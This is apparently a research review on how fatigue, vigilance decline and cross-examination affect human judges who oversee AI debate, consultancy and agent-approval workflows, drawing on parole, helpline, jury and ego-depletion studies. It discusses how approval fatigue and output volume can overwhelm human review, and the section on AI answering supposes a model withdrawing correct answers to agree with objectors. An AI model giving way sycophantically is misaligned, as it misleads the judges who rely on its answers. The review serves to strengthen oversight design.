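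Practising with frequent targets still seems worthwhile. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. Planting known errors among the real material would also keep errors from becoming too rare. Frequent targets are likely to cause more false alarms, so somebody needs time to check what the judges flag.

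### How far judging resembles a vigil

An auditor who reads AI output with few errors has a task much like Mackworth's, because most of the material needs no response and a lapse goes unnoticed unless it coincides with an error. By contrast, a judge who questions a debater has something to do in every round.

| | Clock test | Scanning a finished transcript | Questioning a debater |
|---|---|---|---|
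| When the person has to respond | About once in 100 steps | Rarely, if the AI is usually right | Every round |
| How long the evidence stays available | A moment | As long as the reader wants | As long as the reader wants |
| Who sets the pace | The machine | The reader | The judge and the debaters |

Scanning is also easier than a vigil in two respects. First, a false statement stays on the page, whereas a skipped step on Mackworth's clock was gone in a moment. Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent, reviewing the research in 1971, expected no decline in detection when signals do not disappear. Similarly, in Teichner's data, detection of brief pauses in a moving clock hand declined far less over time when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds than when they were shorter. However, an error staying on the page helps only if the judge reads that part carefully or comes back to it. Second,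 readers can set their own pace, which has improved performance in vigilance experiments.

Parasuraman proposed that having to remember earlier material might make the decline worse. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* with 57 students who looked at pairs of letters for 40 minutes. Some only had to compare the two letters on the screen, while others had to compare them with a combination they had memorised. The second group's accuracy declined faster only when the researchers counted slow answers as wrong. Eye tracking showed that people in both groups took longer over each pair as time went on. A judge with no deadline might therefore slow down before making more mistakes, and a strict time limit per round could turn that slowness into errors.

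Studies of more complex tasks give conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours. They missed many signals, but their performance declined little or not at all. Jerison, using three displays, found instead that performance declined from the very first signals. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands help only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns.

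Keeping people busy doesn't always prevent their attention from declining either. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), 123 people detected targets on a screen while doing a tracking task based on driving. Performance on some measures declined within about 12 minutes, with the timing depending on the measure and on how fast the targets came. Judges also multitask when they ask questions, read replies and update a credence, although they can usually pause between these tasks.

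Inspecting medical images is closer to reviewing AI output, because the inspector looks for rare, subtle and important signs. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose sensitivity did not fall over time, and suggest that the high stakes may be part of the reason. But they also cite declines in realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance, so high stakes do not reliably prevent a decline.

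None of these tasks required people to follow an argument. The "cognitive" tasks in the 1995 meta-analysis used letters, digits or other symbols, and one required people to spot a zero among blurry digits. Shalev compares vigilance to proofreading, where a spelling mistake is easy to find in one sentence and harder to find in a long text, but this is an illustration, not an experiment. The decrement is a reasonable worry for an auditor scanning a transcript, but vigilance research gives little indication of whether or when a judge's performance would decline in an active debate.

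Debate could also expose the judge to errors more often, because in a cross-examination protocol the judge looks only at the step the opponent has picked out. But if the AI is right in 98 of 100 cases and its opponent has to object every time, 98 of the objections will be unfounded. The judge may then learn to dismiss every objection, just as an observer watching the clock learns to expect no signal. Assigning the first debater the wrong answer in half of the cases, as Michael and colleagues did with their consultants, would keep valid objections common.

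### Choosing the length of a sitting

Teichner's averages give a rough estimate of how much detection would improve with shorter sittings in scanning work. Suppose that detection falls by up to 10 percentage points, that half of the remaining loss happens every 15 minutes, and that each break restores the judge completely. The loss after t minutes is then 10 × (1 − 2^(−t/15)) points.

| Length of sitting | Loss at the end | Average loss over the sitting |
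|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 30 minutes | 7.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 60 minutes | 9.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 120 minutes | 10.0 points | 8.2 points |

Cutting a sitting from an hour to 30 minutes would help judges catch, on average, one more of every 50 errors. That is worthwhile if the break is short. But if judges needed Mackworth's half-hour break after every half hour of work, they would get through only half as much material, and the designer might catch more errors by having a second person read the same transcript.

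A pause every 15 to 30 minutes is a sensible starting point for scanning, with brief interruptions in between if they don't make the judge lose track of the material. The designer can then insert known errors at random points early and late in each sitting, and adjust the sitting's length according to how many of these errors the judge catches and how many sound steps the judge wrongly flags.

Debates in existing experiments are short enough that there is little reason to interrupt a case. Judgements in Khan and colleagues' study took about nine minutes each, and at that pace a break after every second or third case would keep most sittings under half an hour. In a longer case, the break should come at the end of a round, when the judge has read both sides and doesn't have to remember an unanswered claim.

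## Limiting the number of cases per judge

Decision fatigue is the proposed tendency to make worse decisions, or to drift towards the default option, after many decisions in a row. If the effect is large, a designer has to cap the number of cases per judge as well as the length of each sitting, because a judge who takes a break after every third case could still hear thirty cases in a day. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards, and researchers have disputed what it means.

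### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks that split the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end.

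Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges took the easier option of refusing, which left the prisoner's situation as it was. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written rulings were about half as long. When the researchers put both the number of cases and the minutes spent on them into one analysis, only the number of cases predicted refusals. That would favour a cap on cases over a cap on minutes, but cases and minutes were so closely correlated (0.72) that the data can't separate their effects well.

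Even taken at face value, the result shows which option the judges chose, not whether they chose correctly. They may have become stricter about release late in the morning but still distinguished risky prisoners from safe ones as well as before.

### How a judge who never tires could produce the same curve

The parole result depends on late cases being similar to early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that the cases were similar because their order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the judge learned the details of a case only when it began. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disagreed after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They found that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each stretch and were less likely to get parole, as Glöckner (2016) recounts in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline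 remained after they accounted for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was still as large.

Glöckner's own objection would apply even if the cases arrived in random order. He simulated a judge who makes no errors, never tires, and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to finish before the break, the judge leaves it until afterwards. Approvals take longer than refusals, so the cases heard just before a break are mostly refusals.

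In the simulation, 36 of every 100 cases deserve approval and 64 deserve refusal. If five minutes remain before a break, only about four of the approvals (12 per cent) would fit, compared with about 29 of the refusals (46 per cent). The judge would therefore approve roughly 13 per cent of the cases heard in that slot. The postponed cases, which are more often approvals, are heard first after the break and raise the approval rate there above 36 per cent. The resulting curve resembled the one from the parole boards.

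This explanation requires the judge to guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the curve went flat. A smaller drop of roughly 15 per cent returned when he made each ruling slightly resemble the previous one and, like Danziger and colleagues in their graph, left out the last 5 per cent of cases.

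The simulation shows only that the curve could have arisen without fatigue. The size of the drop is another reason to doubt that fatigue explains it. Glöckner converts a fall from 65 to 5 per cent into a standardised difference (d) of 1.96, which means the two groups' averages are almost two standard deviations apart. Laboratory studies of mental depletion had found effects many times smaller.

A debate protocol could create the same illusion. Suppose judges pick cases from a queue and choose short debates when lunch is near. If debates are short mainly when the answer is obvious, judges will look more accurate just before lunch, which will hide any real decline. A designer can prevent this by giving each judge a fixed list of cases, in random order, to finish before the break.

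### Nurses at the start and end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish telephone helpline, who question each caller and rate on a five-step scale how urgently the person needs to see someone. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses starting an afternoon shift take calls from the same queue, so chance largely determines which of them a caller reaches. The researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before they received the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

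The main comparison used 9,648 calls from the hours when the shifts overlapped. Morning-shift nurses had worked 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls on average, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for afternoon-shift nurses. If fatigue makes people more cautious, the morning nurses should have given higher urgency ratings. If it makes them rely more on habit, they should have chosen their own usual rating for each type of complaint more often.

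Neither difference was large enough to matter much. Morning nurses rated calls as more urgent by d = 0.05, or one extra step on the scale for every 14 calls. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 1.07 times as high at the end of a shift, so a nurse who chose it half of the time when fresh would choose it about 52 per cent of the time by then. In a second comparison, between calls just before and just after a break, both estimates went slightly in the opposite direction.

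Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That ratio overstates the evidence against a small effect, because their analysis treated very large effects as plausible in advance, and the absence of such effects counted against the fatigue hypothesis. The interval around the urgency estimate, −0.002 to 0.102, is more informative. It barely includes zero, but even its upper end is only about one extra step of urgency in every seven calls.

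The same data also contain a pattern that could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3 per cent at around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues put little weight on this difference, because people who call in the evening probably have different problems from those who call in the morning.

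*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), an earlier study of about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a similar helpline in Scotland, had reached a different conclusion. Andersson and colleagues cite research of this kind as finding that urgency ratings rose with time since the last break. The Swedish study is larger, and differences between callers are less likely to distort its comparison of shifts. However, it did not measure whether the ratings were correct. Its nurses also had a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks, so it provides little evidence about people who work without breaks.

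### Doctors, loan officers and financial analysts

Other large studies did find people drifting towards an easy option as the day went on. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* (Neprash and Barnett, 2019) examined 678,319 appointments with 5,603 American doctors, all for patients who had a new painful condition and had received no opioids in the past year. The opioid prescribing rate, adjusted for differences between patients and between doctors, rose from 4.0 per cent in the first three appointments of the day to 5.3 per cent in the 19th to 21st. Prescriptions for anti-inflammatory drugs and referrals to physical therapy showed no similar pattern.

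About 70 per cent of that rise had already happened by the 10th to 12th appointments, so a cap that removed only the last few patients would have prevented little of it. Doctors also prescribed more opioids when they were running late, even compared with other appointments in the same hour. The rate rose from 4.4 per cent for appointments that began less than ten minutes late to 5.2 per cent for those that began at least an hour late. Writing a prescription is quicker than explaining the alternatives, so hurry could explain much of the rise over the day. If so, a looser timetable would help more than a shorter list of patients.

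In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 requests from a bank's business customers to change the terms of a loan. Thirty credit officers decided the requests over one month, averaging 46 a day each. Before eleven in the morning, a typical request had a 36.3 per cent chance of approval. Between one and two in the afternoon, the chance was 4.2 percentage points lower. It recovered by mid-afternoon and fell again after five.

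This study also offers some evidence about decision quality, because the bank knew which customers later repaid. Baer and Schnall estimate that approving requests at the early-morning rate would have led to 32 more repaid loans and about $509,000 more revenue for the month. The estimate assumes that approval made repayment more likely. Officers may instead have approved customers who looked more reliable in ways that the bank's records did not capture.

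The bank study covers many decisions but provides limited evidence about caseload. Baer and Schnall knew the time of each decision but not when officers took breaks, and they did not compare officers who had decided five cases by noon with officers who had decided fifty. The dip might reflect hunger or a wish to clear the queue before lunch, rather than the number of cases decided.

Accuracy is easier to score in financial forecasting. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb on days when they issued many forecasts. Here too, busy days may differ from quiet ones in how hard the forecasts are and how much time each one gets.

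| Study | Decisions | Sign of tiredness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | 1,112 parole rulings | Position since the last meal | Approvals fell from about 65% to almost zero |
| Neprash and Barnett | 678,319 appointments | Position in the day | Opioid prescriptions rose from 4.0% to 5.3% |
| Baer and Schnall | 26,501 loan requests | Time of day | Typical approval chance fell from 36.3% to 32.1% at lunchtime |
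| Andersson and colleagues | 9,648 helpline calls in the main test | End or start of a shift | Urgency higher by d = 0.05, within chance |

Research on medical decisions is just as divided. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on health workers in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?*, the review covered 82 studies, and only 45 per cent of its tests found a significant effect. If there were no effect and researchers reported every test, about 5 per cent would be significant by chance. But Andersson and colleagues warn that researchers in this field can choose among many analyses after seeing the data, and can interpret almost any pattern as fatigue. For example, tired nurses might make shorter calls because they ask fewer questions, or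 longer ones because they think more slowly.

### Ego depletion

Much of this research drew on ego depletion, a theory that Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. According to the theory, self-control is a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that takes self-control, another does an easier version, and both then take a second test of self-control. A 2010 analysis of earlier studies found an average effect of d = 0.62, according to Discover magazine's account of the first large attempt to replicate the effect.

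That attempt, published in 2016, involved 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. In a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objected that the first task was too weak. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to resist the habit when the rules changed. The replication used complicated rules without building the habit first.

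Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) responded to such complaints in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* by letting specialists in depletion propose the tasks. Vohs had herself defended the theory. Some of the 36 laboratories had people cross out letters and then measured how long they kept trying to solve impossible puzzles. Others had people write a story under awkward restrictions and then answer questions that required careful estimation. The planned analysis, which excluded 30 per cent of participants under rules set in advance, again found no significant effect. With everyone included, the effect was significant but tiny, at 0.08.

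The last column of the table converts each result into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the depleted group does worse than one from the comparison group, assuming normally distributed scores. A chance of 50 per cent would mean no effect.

| Project | People | Effect (d) | Chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,142 | 0.04 | 51% |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, 12 laboratories | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
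| Vohs and colleagues, 36 laboratories | 3,531 before exclusions | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), 14 samples | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59 to 60% |

The larger effect in the last row comes from a longer and harder first task. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang and colleagues had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a test that repeatedly required them to look away from an eye-catching cue, then tested how well they could hold back a response. The result was consistent across the samples. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review sympathetic to the theory, considers its replicability well established and credits longer, more tiring tasks.

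Half an hour of unbroken effort may therefore make self-control a little worse, while a few minutes have almost no effect. For a protocol, this supports breaks more than a daily cap. Participants did one long task, so the results don't show what happens to someone who decides twenty cases with pauses in between. The experiments also tested holding back a response, which is very different from weighing an argument.

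Decision fatigue could exist even if willpower is not a limited resource. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions instead on the idea that thinking feels more effortful to tired people, who then gather less information and rely more on what they already believe. The nurses they studied showed little sign of that either.

### Approving one request after another

Many people now supervise AI agents that ask for permission as they work, for example before changing a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also cites research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents used shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

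Such shortcuts do not prove tiredness, because a developer can take them on the first request of the morning. Mitchell and colleagues make an argument about how companies design oversight, drawing on several kinds of evidence, including developers' accounts of finding the work dull. To show fatigue, a study would have to compare how the same people treat similar requests early and late.

A high approval rate does not by itself show whether a reviewer is careful, because the rate also depends on how many requests deserve refusal. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, and four of them deserve refusal. A reviewer who catches all four approves 98 per cent, and one who catches only one approves 99.5 per cent. If a better agent makes only one bad request in 200, a reviewer who makes no mistakes also approves 99.5 per cent.

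A rise in approvals over the day could reflect fatigue, but the agent may also do its risky work first, or the reviewer may have learned which commands are harmless. The designer needs to know what share of bad requests the reviewer refuses, and whether that share falls when the bad requests come late in the day. If most requests are trivial, removing them from the queue would do more to preserve reviewers' attention than asking them to concentrate harder.

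Code review raises a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Comments per line can fall without individual reviewers wearing out. If a team writes 50 comments on 5,000 lines one month and 50 on 20,000 the next, the rate falls by three quarters even though the team has done as much reviewing as before. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues see the volume of AI output as the main danger because it can overwhelm human oversight well before AI writes anything that experts could not understand.

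Capping caseloads can leave much of the work without human review. If ten reviewers each take at most 20 changes a day and the agents produce 1,000, at least 800 go unreviewed, and the designer has to decide what happens to them. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which independent examiners select some of the work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the work has to stop until somebody understands it.

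A designer can test whether annotators tire during long sessions of labeling AI outputs by giving each annotator the same items in a different random order. If annotators label an item correctly less often when it comes late, its position is the likely cause, because the item has not changed. Checking only how often annotators choose each answer could miss fatigue, because an annotator who has begun to choose at random between two outputs will still pick each about half of the time.

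### Choosing and training judges for endurance

Practice can improve a judge's accuracy without improving stamina. Suppose a group gets 80 per cent of cases right in the first hour of a day and 70 per cent in the last. If training raises those figures to 85 and 75, the group has become more skilled but has no more endurance, since its accuracy still drops by ten points. If the figures become 80 and 77, its endurance has improved. A designer who measures only average accuracy would prefer the first result, which averages 80, to the second, which averages 78.5. But the second would be more useful in a protocol with long days, and the designer would need separate scores for early and late cases to see this.

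The comparison also needs a group that judges for the same number of days without the training. People get used to an interface and learn which arguments recur, which could reduce the decline even without training.

Personality questionnaires are unlikely to identify tireless judges. Vohs and colleagues measured people's general self-control, their beliefs about willpower and how readily they act on decisions, and none of these changed the size of the depletion effect. However, the overall effect was so close to zero that such differences would have been hard to find. In a secondary analysis, people who reported more fatigue showed a larger effect. That gives some reason to let judges stop when they say they are tired, although the participants may have felt tired because the task was going badly.

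### Setting a daily caseload

None of this research identifies a number of cases at which judgement fails. The Swedish helpline is the most useful comparison, because its nurses question a caller and then give a verdict, much as the judge in a consultancy does. Calls lasted 7.6 minutes on average, so 25.6 calls take about three and a quarter hours. Each judgement in the study by Khan and colleagues took about nine minutes, so a judge could complete 21 debates in the same time.

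Around 20 short cases a day, with a proper lunch and other breaks, is therefore a reasonable upper limit to test. This figure is inferred from a different job and from ratings that nobody checked for accuracy. Where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, a designer could start with ten cases and raise the number if judges do as well on the late cases as on the early ones. If cases vary widely in length, limiting total judging time makes more sense than limiting the number of cases, since ten hour-long disputes would take about three times as long as those 25.6 calls.

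A designer can be fairly confident that the accuracy of judges who take breaks will not fall as sharply as the parole curve suggests. A decline of a few percentage points is harder to rule out, but it may not justify a low cap. If a judge gets 88 per cent of the first ten cases right and 84 per cent of the next ten, cutting the day from twenty cases to ten would raise average accuracy from 86 to 88 per cent but require twice as many judges. Having some of those extra judges give a second opinion on doubtful cases might raise accuracy more, given how much Khan and colleagues gained by pooling verdicts.

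Scheduling needs as much care as the number of cases. In Neprash and Barnett's study, doctors' decisions shifted more when they ran late, so a judge with 15 cases and enough time for each may do better than one rushing through ten. Slots should be long enough for the slower cases, and a judge who falls behind should be able to hand over the last case instead of hurrying it.

The harm from any drift also depends on what the easy option does. A loan officer who wants to be finished refuses the request, which costs the bank some revenue. A person supervising a coding agent clicks "approve", and the agent does whatever it was about to do. Making it just as easy to pass the request to a colleague would give a tired judge a safer option.

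## Questioning over many rounds: evidence from the courtroom

Witnesses under cross-examination can also take the easy option of agreeing with the lawyer. In an adversarial trial, witnesses first answer questions from the side that called them. The opposing lawyer then questions them, hoping to win helpful admissions or make the jury doubt their evidence. Courtroom cross-examination resembles a long consultancy, unlike the debate protocol of the same name.

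In court, this takes stamina from the lawyer who asks, the witness who answers and the jurors who listen. AI oversight divides the work differently:

| Task | In court | In debate | In consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Lawyer | The opposing AI, sometimes the judge | The judge |
| Answering | Witness | An AI | The AI adviser |
| Listening and deciding | Jurors | The judge | The judge |

A consultancy judge therefore does the work of both lawyer and juror. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), in *Disorder in the courtroom?*, note that lawyers can plan their general line of questioning but not each question, which may be one reason their questions are so convoluted. The experiments they review measured how questioning affected witnesses but not how it tired lawyers, so they don't show how long a judge can keep asking good questions.

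### Witnesses who give up true answers

Many lawyers believe that cross-examination does not harm truthful witnesses. Zajac and Hayne tested this in 2003 with 5- and 6-year-olds. They took the children on a surprise visit to a police station and, six weeks later, asked them four yes-or-no questions about it. After another eight months, an interviewer tried to talk each child out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, if a child remembered trying on handcuffs, the interviewer asked several confusing questions about them, then suggested that somebody had told the child to say so.

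Eighty-five per cent of these children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, and their final accuracy was no better than guessing. A listener therefore could not tell from a change of answer which answer was true.

Children aged 9 and 10 changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43 per cent of their right answers. That is enough to lower accuracy when most first answers are right. A child who starts with eight right answers out of ten would lose three or four of them and could gain at most two by correcting both mistakes.

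A second interview reduces accuracy somewhat, whatever its style. O'Neill and Zajac cross-examined one group of children and asked another group the original questions again. Accuracy fell in both groups, but several times as much after cross-examination.

Forgetting alone does not explain the children's errors. Righarts and colleagues cross-examined children either a few days or eight months after the first interview, and their accuracy was equally poor after either delay. A week later, another adult asked the original questions again, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. However, this adult had been on the visit with the children, which may have encouraged them to tell the truth.

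Cross-examination can also expose a lie. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, researchers coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. More of the children who had lied told the truth when cross-examined than when asked the original questions again. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations.

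These experiments were much shorter than real cross-examinations, in which children may testify for several hours or over more than one day. The protocol that Zajac and her colleagues use has at most 40 questions. They point out that longer questioning gives children more chances to become confused, and that some may agree with the lawyer just to make it stop. Both are plausible, but how often either happens has not been measured, so the experiments can't show how much more often a witness gives way in the third hour than in the first ten minutes.

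### Adults and confusing questions

Adults are vulnerable too. In 1988, Turtle and Wells showed a film of a simulated abduction to adults and to children aged 8 and 12. The next day, they asked everyone ten direct questions and ten cross-examination questions. All three age groups were less accurate on the cross-examination questions. However, Turtle and Wells did not describe their questions in enough detail for others to judge how closely they resembled a lawyer's.

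In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed twenty-two students a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined the students and tried to change their answers on four important points. Sixteen changed at least one answer, three changed three, and accuracy fell by 26 per cent. This is a large effect from a small sample, and some students had earlier discussed the video with a partner who had seen a slightly different version.

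A question's wording can cause errors even when nobody is applying pressure. Someone who remembers a locked door may not know whether to answer yes or no to "Is it not right that the door was not locked?" Experiments with adults have found more errors on questions with negatives like these, but mixed results on leading questions, which suggest an answer. People who notice that an interviewer is steering them may become sceptical and stop going along.

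People don't always know when a question has confused them. In a 1995 experiment described by Zajac and colleagues, Perry and colleagues questioned children and adolescents about a video, using either simple language or "lawyerese", which included double negatives and several questions in one. More than 90 per cent could tell whether they had understood a simple question. Of those who believed they had understood a question in lawyerese, only 54 per cent were right.

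Letting witnesses object to a question helps. The children in *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* were right 85 per cent of the time in a well-conducted interview and 59 per cent of the time under suggestive questioning. Those who corrected the interviewer did better. A consultancy judge could ask one short question at a time and tell the adviser to say so if a question assumes something false. The judge would then also know what a "yes" meant.

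### An AI does not tire, but it may give way

An AI can answer its fortieth question as readily as its first, so extra rounds of debate between two AIs tire only the human judge. In court, a long cross-examination also tires the lawyer and the witness, which gives both a reason to finish. AI debaters have no such reason, so the designer has to limit the number of rounds.

An AI that never tires can still be inconsistent. A language model generates each answer from the conversation so far, often with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Objections also become part of the conversation, and if a model has learned in training to agree with people who object, it may withdraw a correct answer in the third round.

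Repeating a question, even neutrally, can hint that the first answer was wrong. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, found that 4- and 5-year-olds were more likely to change an answer when the person asking again knew the right answer than when that person did not. This is sensible, since someone who knows the answer has less reason to repeat the question if the first reply was right. A model trained on human conversation might pick up the same habit, though this is an inference from research on young children. A judge who only wants to reread an explanation should say so, or look back at the transcript.

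How much a judge should infer from a withdrawn answer depends on how often the model withdraws right answers. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 50 per cent likely to be right, and the model then withdraws it under questioning. If the model withdraws half of its wrong answers and 40 per cent of its right ones, the judge's estimate should fall only to 44 per cent. If it withdraws the same share of wrong answers but only 5 per cent of right ones, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent.

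A designer can estimate these rates by adapting O'Neill and Zajac's experiment, using questions with known answers. After the model's first reply, the designer repeats some questions neutrally and challenges the model on others for several rounds. The designer then asks the original question in several new conversations, much as Righarts and colleagues brought in a different adult. If the model reliably gives the right answer again, the pressure of the conversation probably made it withdraw that answer. The rates have to be measured on the model that will do the work, because those for children don't apply to it and an earlier model may have behaved differently.

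Starting new conversations could also spare the judge some rounds in a real case. The judge could put the disputed point to several fresh copies of the model and compare their answers, rather than press one tireless model until it changes its answer. Agreement would not prove the answer right, since the copies can share a mistake, but disagreement would show that the point needs further checking.

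### Jurors in long trials

Jurors are the nearest courtroom counterpart to human judges in AI oversight, and the evidence on how they cope with long trials comes mostly from their own accounts. In *Jury Service in Lengthy Civil Trials*, Cecil, Lind and Bermant (1987) interviewed 99 jurors from long American trials and 81 from short ones. They matched the trials as closely as possible by judge and type of case. Most employed jurors in the long trials missed more than a month of work, compared with a week or less for most in the short trials.

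| Jurors' answers | Long trials | Short trials |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence was difficult or very difficult | 46% | 29% |
| Attention wandered at least occasionally | 46% | 24% |
| Evidence was interesting or very interesting | 87% | 86% |

Jurors' attention wandered more in the long trials than in the short ones, even though about as many found the evidence interesting. It may not have wandered for a larger share of the time, because a juror who sits for two months has many more chances to drift off than one who sits for three days. The interviews often took place years after the trial and recorded jurors' beliefs about their own attention and understanding. The long cases may also have been harder from the start, despite the matching.

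Brian Bornstein, a jury researcher, said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that jurors in longer trials clearly stop paying attention for long periods, and that it is not unusual to see American jurors asleep. This is an expert's impression, without a rate or an hour at which the lapses start.

Jurors can also fail to follow a long trial for reasons unrelated to stamina. Cecil and colleagues describe a five-month computer-industry case that ended with a deadlocked jury. The foreman told the judge that such a case needed jurors who were computer technicians, lawyers and economists. A shorter trial would not have given them that knowledge. Another juror, however, thought that a jury could definitely decide such a case. *Juror comprehension and complexity* draws on studies of three jury systems to dispute the idea that complexity generally reduces comprehension. It argues that jurors'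 difficulties are often specific to the trial.

Mock trials allow better control but are far too short to show how people cope with weeks of evidence. Those in the main note-taking experiments lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, while an average American criminal trial lasts five days. Horowitz and Bordens used two versions of a civil trial, but the complex version ran only 14 minutes longer than the simple one (72 minutes versus 58), and any effect could have come from the complexity rather than the length. Jury research does not show how well judges perform in the third hour of a case.

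### Notes and transcripts

Note-taking has much stronger support. In *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval*, Thorley, Baxter and Lorek showed 130 people a 30-minute recording of a murder trial. Some took no notes, some wrote on blank paper, and some used a notebook with a heading for each witness and separate spaces for the prosecution and defence. Notebook users wrote down 26 per cent of the trial's 210 facts, compared with 15 per cent for people with blank paper.

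Everyone who took notes later recalled more than those who took none, even when the researchers removed the notes before the test. Writing notes therefore helped people take in the evidence. People who could consult their structured notebooks recalled the most, whereas being able to consult notes on blank paper made no difference to recall. Notes also made no difference when people only had to tell true statements about the trial from false ones.

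That last result may explain why experiments in real courts were disappointing. Heuer and Penrod (1988), in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, randomly allowed or forbade note-taking in 67 Wisconsin trials. Jurors who took notes did no better on multiple-choice tests, taken without their notes an average of about two days after the trial. Multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, much as true-or-false statements do, so the tests may have missed an advantage in unaided recall. A second experiment, covering 160 trials, doesn't settle this because it asked jurors only how well they thought they remembered.

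In the second experiment, jurors took proportionally more notes on the defence case, which comes last, than on the prosecution case. This suggests that they kept up their note-taking as the trial went on, although the quantity of notes is weak evidence of their quality. Notes can also create extra work. One Australian juror recalled a fellow juror who filled 17 exercise books and wanted to go through all of them during deliberations.

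Debate judges may benefit from taking notes even though they already have a transcript. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of eight courtroom techniques, describes an experiment in which Horowitz and ForsterLee showed 195 people an hour-long civil trial with a legally correct outcome. Jurors with a transcript recalled the evidence as well as jurors with their own notes, but only note-taking helped juries reach the correct outcome. The researchers suspected that the transcript was too long to navigate. In another experiment, 92 students remembered more facts with a chronology and other short aids than with a transcript alone.

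In a long debate, a judge would probably benefit more from a page with a heading for each disputed point and space for both sides' best evidence than from blank paper. The judge should fill it in personally, since writing was part of what helped jurors remember. An interface that compiles the notes automatically saves effort but may lose that benefit.

### Questions, instructions and summaries

There is less evidence than one might expect that letting jurors ask questions keeps them involved. In Heuer and Penrod's two field experiments, reported in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996), questions helped jurors understand the facts and eased their doubts, but did not help get to the truth. In a mock trial about DNA evidence, juries that could ask questions and take notes understood the science no better than juries that could do neither.

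Jurors also asked few questions. In 33 of the Wisconsin trials, they submitted 88, fewer than three per trial. They had to give the judge their questions in writing, and the lawyers could object. In a survey of 361 jurors in England, 67 per cent had wanted to ask something, but only half of those felt able to. A judge who asks nothing in an AI debate may therefore be confused or embarrassed rather than satisfied. Inviting judges after each round to say what remains unclear would make it easier for them to speak up, but the prompt should be optional, because Khan and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when judges could intervene.

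Help given before and after the evidence has a better record. The Scottish Government review concludes that telling jurors about the legal issues at the start improves their memory and understanding, and finds no sign that it makes them decide too early. It also supports plain-language instructions and "routes to verdict", which are series of questions that help jurors apply the law to the evidence. In a debate, the designer could tell the judge before the first round what each answer would require, then provide a short list of questions to settle before the verdict. These aids would add a few minutes of reading, but the judge would no longer have to work out the criteria while following the argument.

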